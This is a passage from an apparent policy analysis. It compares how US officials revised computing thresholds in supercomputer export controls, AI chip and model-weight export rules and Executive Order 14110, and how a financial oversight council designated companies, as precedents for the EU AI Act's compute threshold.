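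The January 2002 increase shows how heavily officials could rely on industry's claims. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. President Bush then predicted in a report to Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which ran at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. The report listed ten companies, but when GAO contacted them, only one, Unisys, was making such a server.

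Commerce officials told GAO that they hadn't formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also said the department lacked the resources to do so. The threat to sales looked small, since exporters had applied for only 16 licences at or above 85,000 MTOPS in 2001 and Commerce had approved all but one.

### How Congress tried to slow the increases

Congress wanted more coverage than the President did. After the 1996 changes, an IBM subsidiary illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory; it later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. Congress responded to the shipment with rules in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998. Clinton signed the act in November 1997 despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

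Under the act, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and the government's arms control agency then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check on every such machine after delivery.

The President could change the 2,000 figure, but first had to send four congressional committees a report. The text in the U.S. Code requires it to cover

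- how far other countries already sold computers between the old level and the new one
- every militarily significant use of computers at the new level
- what those uses would mean for US national security.

The President then had to wait 180 days, which Congress shortened to 60 in October 2000. The wait gave Congress time to act, but Congress could stop an increase only by passing a law, which the President could veto.

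The rules made it easier to add countries to the list than to remove them. The President could add a country immediately, but had to wait 120 days to remove one and could not remove China or Russia at all. The list grew only from 50 to 52 countries by December 2000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Estonia, Lithuania and Latvia left it soon afterwards.

The act did little to slow the increases. Presidents announced five in the two and a half years from July 1999, and GAO found their justifications inadequate. Bush's report of December 2001 barely addressed what Russia or China might do with faster machines, although computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. Congress had asked for the right information and had auditors to check it, but the increases took effect anyway. This supports the claim that outside checks on officials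 can be weak, though here the weakness allowed coverage to shrink.

In January 2001 Clinton said he would rather end these controls but kept them because the act required it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's rules. That December the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security raised a separate, more general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS to match an international agreement, according to its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

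### Whether coverage fell too far

GAO thought presidents were releasing computers from export controls without first working out which ones mattered for security, which is almost the reverse of the mission-creep argument. Johnson cites computers running at 8,000 to 9,000 MTOPS, which the US military used to develop software for ships' infrared tracking systems. From 2000, a Russian or Chinese military buyer could buy one without a licence.

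The administration's best reply was that the controls had stopped working. Buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters, which by early 2000 had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, far above the limit for a single machine. The State Department therefore conceded gaps in the December 2001 report but defended its conclusion. GAO noted that clusters were hard to run and cited a Defense Department analysis that found them less capable than a purpose-built machine. The controls probably still had some value in 2002, but a limit on single machines restricted less and less of the computing power a determined buyer could assemble.

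In December 2005 the countries that coordinate export controls replaced MTOPS with a measure based on floating-point operations. Officials had spent a decade revising the MTOPS threshold, though many experts thought the unit itself was the problem. Training compute could also prove to be the wrong unit, and eventually be replaced, if developers keep making models more capable after training.

The export limit on computers is technically the closest of the older cases to an AI compute threshold, because officials had to revise a single figure for computing power as hardware improved. Its politics differ, however, because an export limit puts American firms at a disadvantage to foreign ones, which gave manufacturers a strong argument for raising it. The AI Act's threshold applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so European developers can still complain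 about cost, but they can't say that a foreign rival could sell the same model there without the same duties. The Commerce Department had to promote exports as well as control them, which made it more receptive to industry than an AI safety office might be.

### AI chips and closed model weights

In October 2022 the Commerce Department widened its controls to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites as reasons China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses.

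The main 2022 rule covered a chip only if its processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a processing performance of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, a version with the same processing performance but a transfer rate of only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence.

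In October 2023 the bureau removed the transfer test. The A800 now needed a licence, even though the figure of 4,800 hadn't changed. The bureau also began to cover chips scoring as little as 1,600 if they packed enough performance into a small area, which stopped buyers from using more of a smaller chip instead. It extended the controls to dozens of other countries. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) notes that one part of the rule instead narrowed a control, on equipment for making chips.

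Officials actively widened the controls here without a new law. At least for the A800, the change served the reasons the bureau had given a year earlier, so it wasn't mission creep in the critics' sense. If an A100 could help China's military, a chip with the same processing performance could help nearly as much.

The next expansion moved further from those reasons. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau published a rule that required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, 2025). The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model.

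The control on weights applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the control excluded open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so its coverage would have narrowed automatically as open models improved.

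In a little over two years, officials had extended controls from chips sold to China to chips sold almost anywhere, and then to AI models. That sequence looks much like what critics of delegated power predict. Each step also had a security argument. Smugglers can move chips through third countries, and a foreign power that obtains a model's weights doesn't need the chips that trained it. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the new controls necessary for national security and foreign policy in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

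The January 2025 rule went far beyond the reasons the bureau gave in 2022, but it is harder to call it mission creep when judged against the statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets officials control a wide range of goods and technology for national security and foreign policy, so Congress had set few limits for them to exceed.

The checks were also weak. The bureau issued all three sets of controls as interim final rules, which can take effect before officials respond to public comments. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the usual public consultation requirements and much of the usual court review. Coverage grew under these conditions, but there is little sign that officials expanded it to get larger budgets. Rivalry with China was reason enough, and it had support in both parties.

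In May 2025, under the new Trump administration, the bureau announced that it would rescind and replace the January rule, and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Exporters would have had to comply from May 15, so the 10^26 threshold for weights never took practical effect. The 2022 and 2023 controls did not depend on that rule and stayed in place.

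The export control on model weights measured training compute in the same unit as the AI laws and used the same threshold as California's. But it restricted where a developer could send a model and required no safety plan or incident report. Its different purpose matters more than these different requirements for predicting what officials will do. Export officials could justify wider chip controls by the harm to a foreign rival, while a safety office that lowers its threshold mostly burdens domestic companies, or others whose business its government wants to keep.

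### Executive Order 14110's reporting thresholds

Biden's 2023 executive order is a closer comparison because it required AI developers to report on their own models. It set interim thresholds and directed the Commerce Department to replace them and keep the new ones updated. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also wrote the chip controls, proposed replacement thresholds in September 2024.

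| What triggers a report | Order's interim figure, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | No separate figure |
| Having a computing cluster | 10^20 operations a second, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second | 10^20 operations a second without sparsity, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second |

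The bureau kept the main figure and narrowed the other conditions. A biological model trained with 10^24 operations met the order's interim condition but not the proposed one. When calculating a cluster's speed, the bureau excluded sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero and can double its advertised speed. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second without sparsity, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach 10^20. With sparsity counted, about 50,000 would be enough. The proposal also required faster network links, which would have excluded some clusters built with ordinary networking equipment.

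This is modest evidence against the claim that officials favour coverage, strengthened by the fact that the same bureau was expanding its chip controls at about that time. The purpose of each power seems to have mattered more than the habits of the office that held it. But the bureau made only one proposal, when the power was new, and it may have chosen the narrower definitions because they were easier to apply.

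President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, so the effect of any later updates is unknown. The order resembled an AI safety threshold in almost every respect, except that it required only reports. Because the power depended on one president's signature, his successor could end it in a day, whereas ending the Commission's power over the EU threshold would take a vote of Parliament or the Council.

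### The council that named four financial companies

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress worried that a company outside ordinary banking supervision could bring down others if it failed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mostly of the heads of existing regulators and chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council could place a non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. Two-thirds of the members, including the chair, had to vote in favor.

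The act set no size threshold for these companies. In 2012 the Council published guidance under which it would first look at companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of five other tests, such as having $20 billion of debt. It would then study each candidate more closely. The Council's power was therefore much more like the Commission's power to designate a single model than its power to change the compute threshold.

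The Council used this power four times, designating the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential that September and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. It also examined large asset managers, which argued that they managed other people's money and posed little danger themselves. In July 2014 the Council shifted its focus from individual firms to the industry's activities, and it never designated an asset manager.

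All four companies left supervision between 2016 and 2018, for different reasons. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, overturned its designation. She found that the Council had departed from its own guidance, without acknowledging it, by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial difficulty. She also faulted the Council for refusing to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018.

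The Council released GE Capital in June 2016, under President Obama, after the company had sold much of its lending business. This was what the law intended, since the company had become less dangerous. AIG had also shrunk a great deal by the time the Council released it in September 2017, but by then the new administration had begun to replace the Council's members, and the vote was split.

Prudential was still one of the country's largest insurers when the Council released it in October 2018. Its case is the best evidence that the election mattered, because the company had changed much less than the Council's membership. Coverage fell to zero while the statute stayed the same, which can be read as officials correcting an overreach or abandoning their task.

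In 2019 the Council changed its guidance to make designation harder, requiring a cost-benefit analysis and giving priority to risky activities over individual companies. In 2023, under Biden appointees, it removed those obstacles, but it had not designated another company by the time they left office in January 2025.

Officials' incentives may explain some of this caution. Most of the Council's members ran other agencies and gained no staff when the Federal Reserve began supervising another company. The companies, like frontier AI developers, had the means and good reason to fight designation. The AI Office differs from the Council because it both advises on designations and supervises the designated models.

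The comparison is also imperfect because a company can leave supervision by shrinking, as GE Capital did. A developer can't reduce the compute already used to train a model, although it can withdraw the model or wait for competitors to overtake it. The law required the Council to review each designation every year, while the Commission reassesses a model only if its developer gives new reasons.

The MetLife judgment may be the most useful precedent for AI developers. The Council had published guidance that the statute didn't require, and the court held it to that guidance. EU courts similarly generally expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or explain why it hasn't. If the Commission publishes detailed criteria for designating models, it will have a clearer basis for acting, but its decisions will also be easier for developers to challenge in court.
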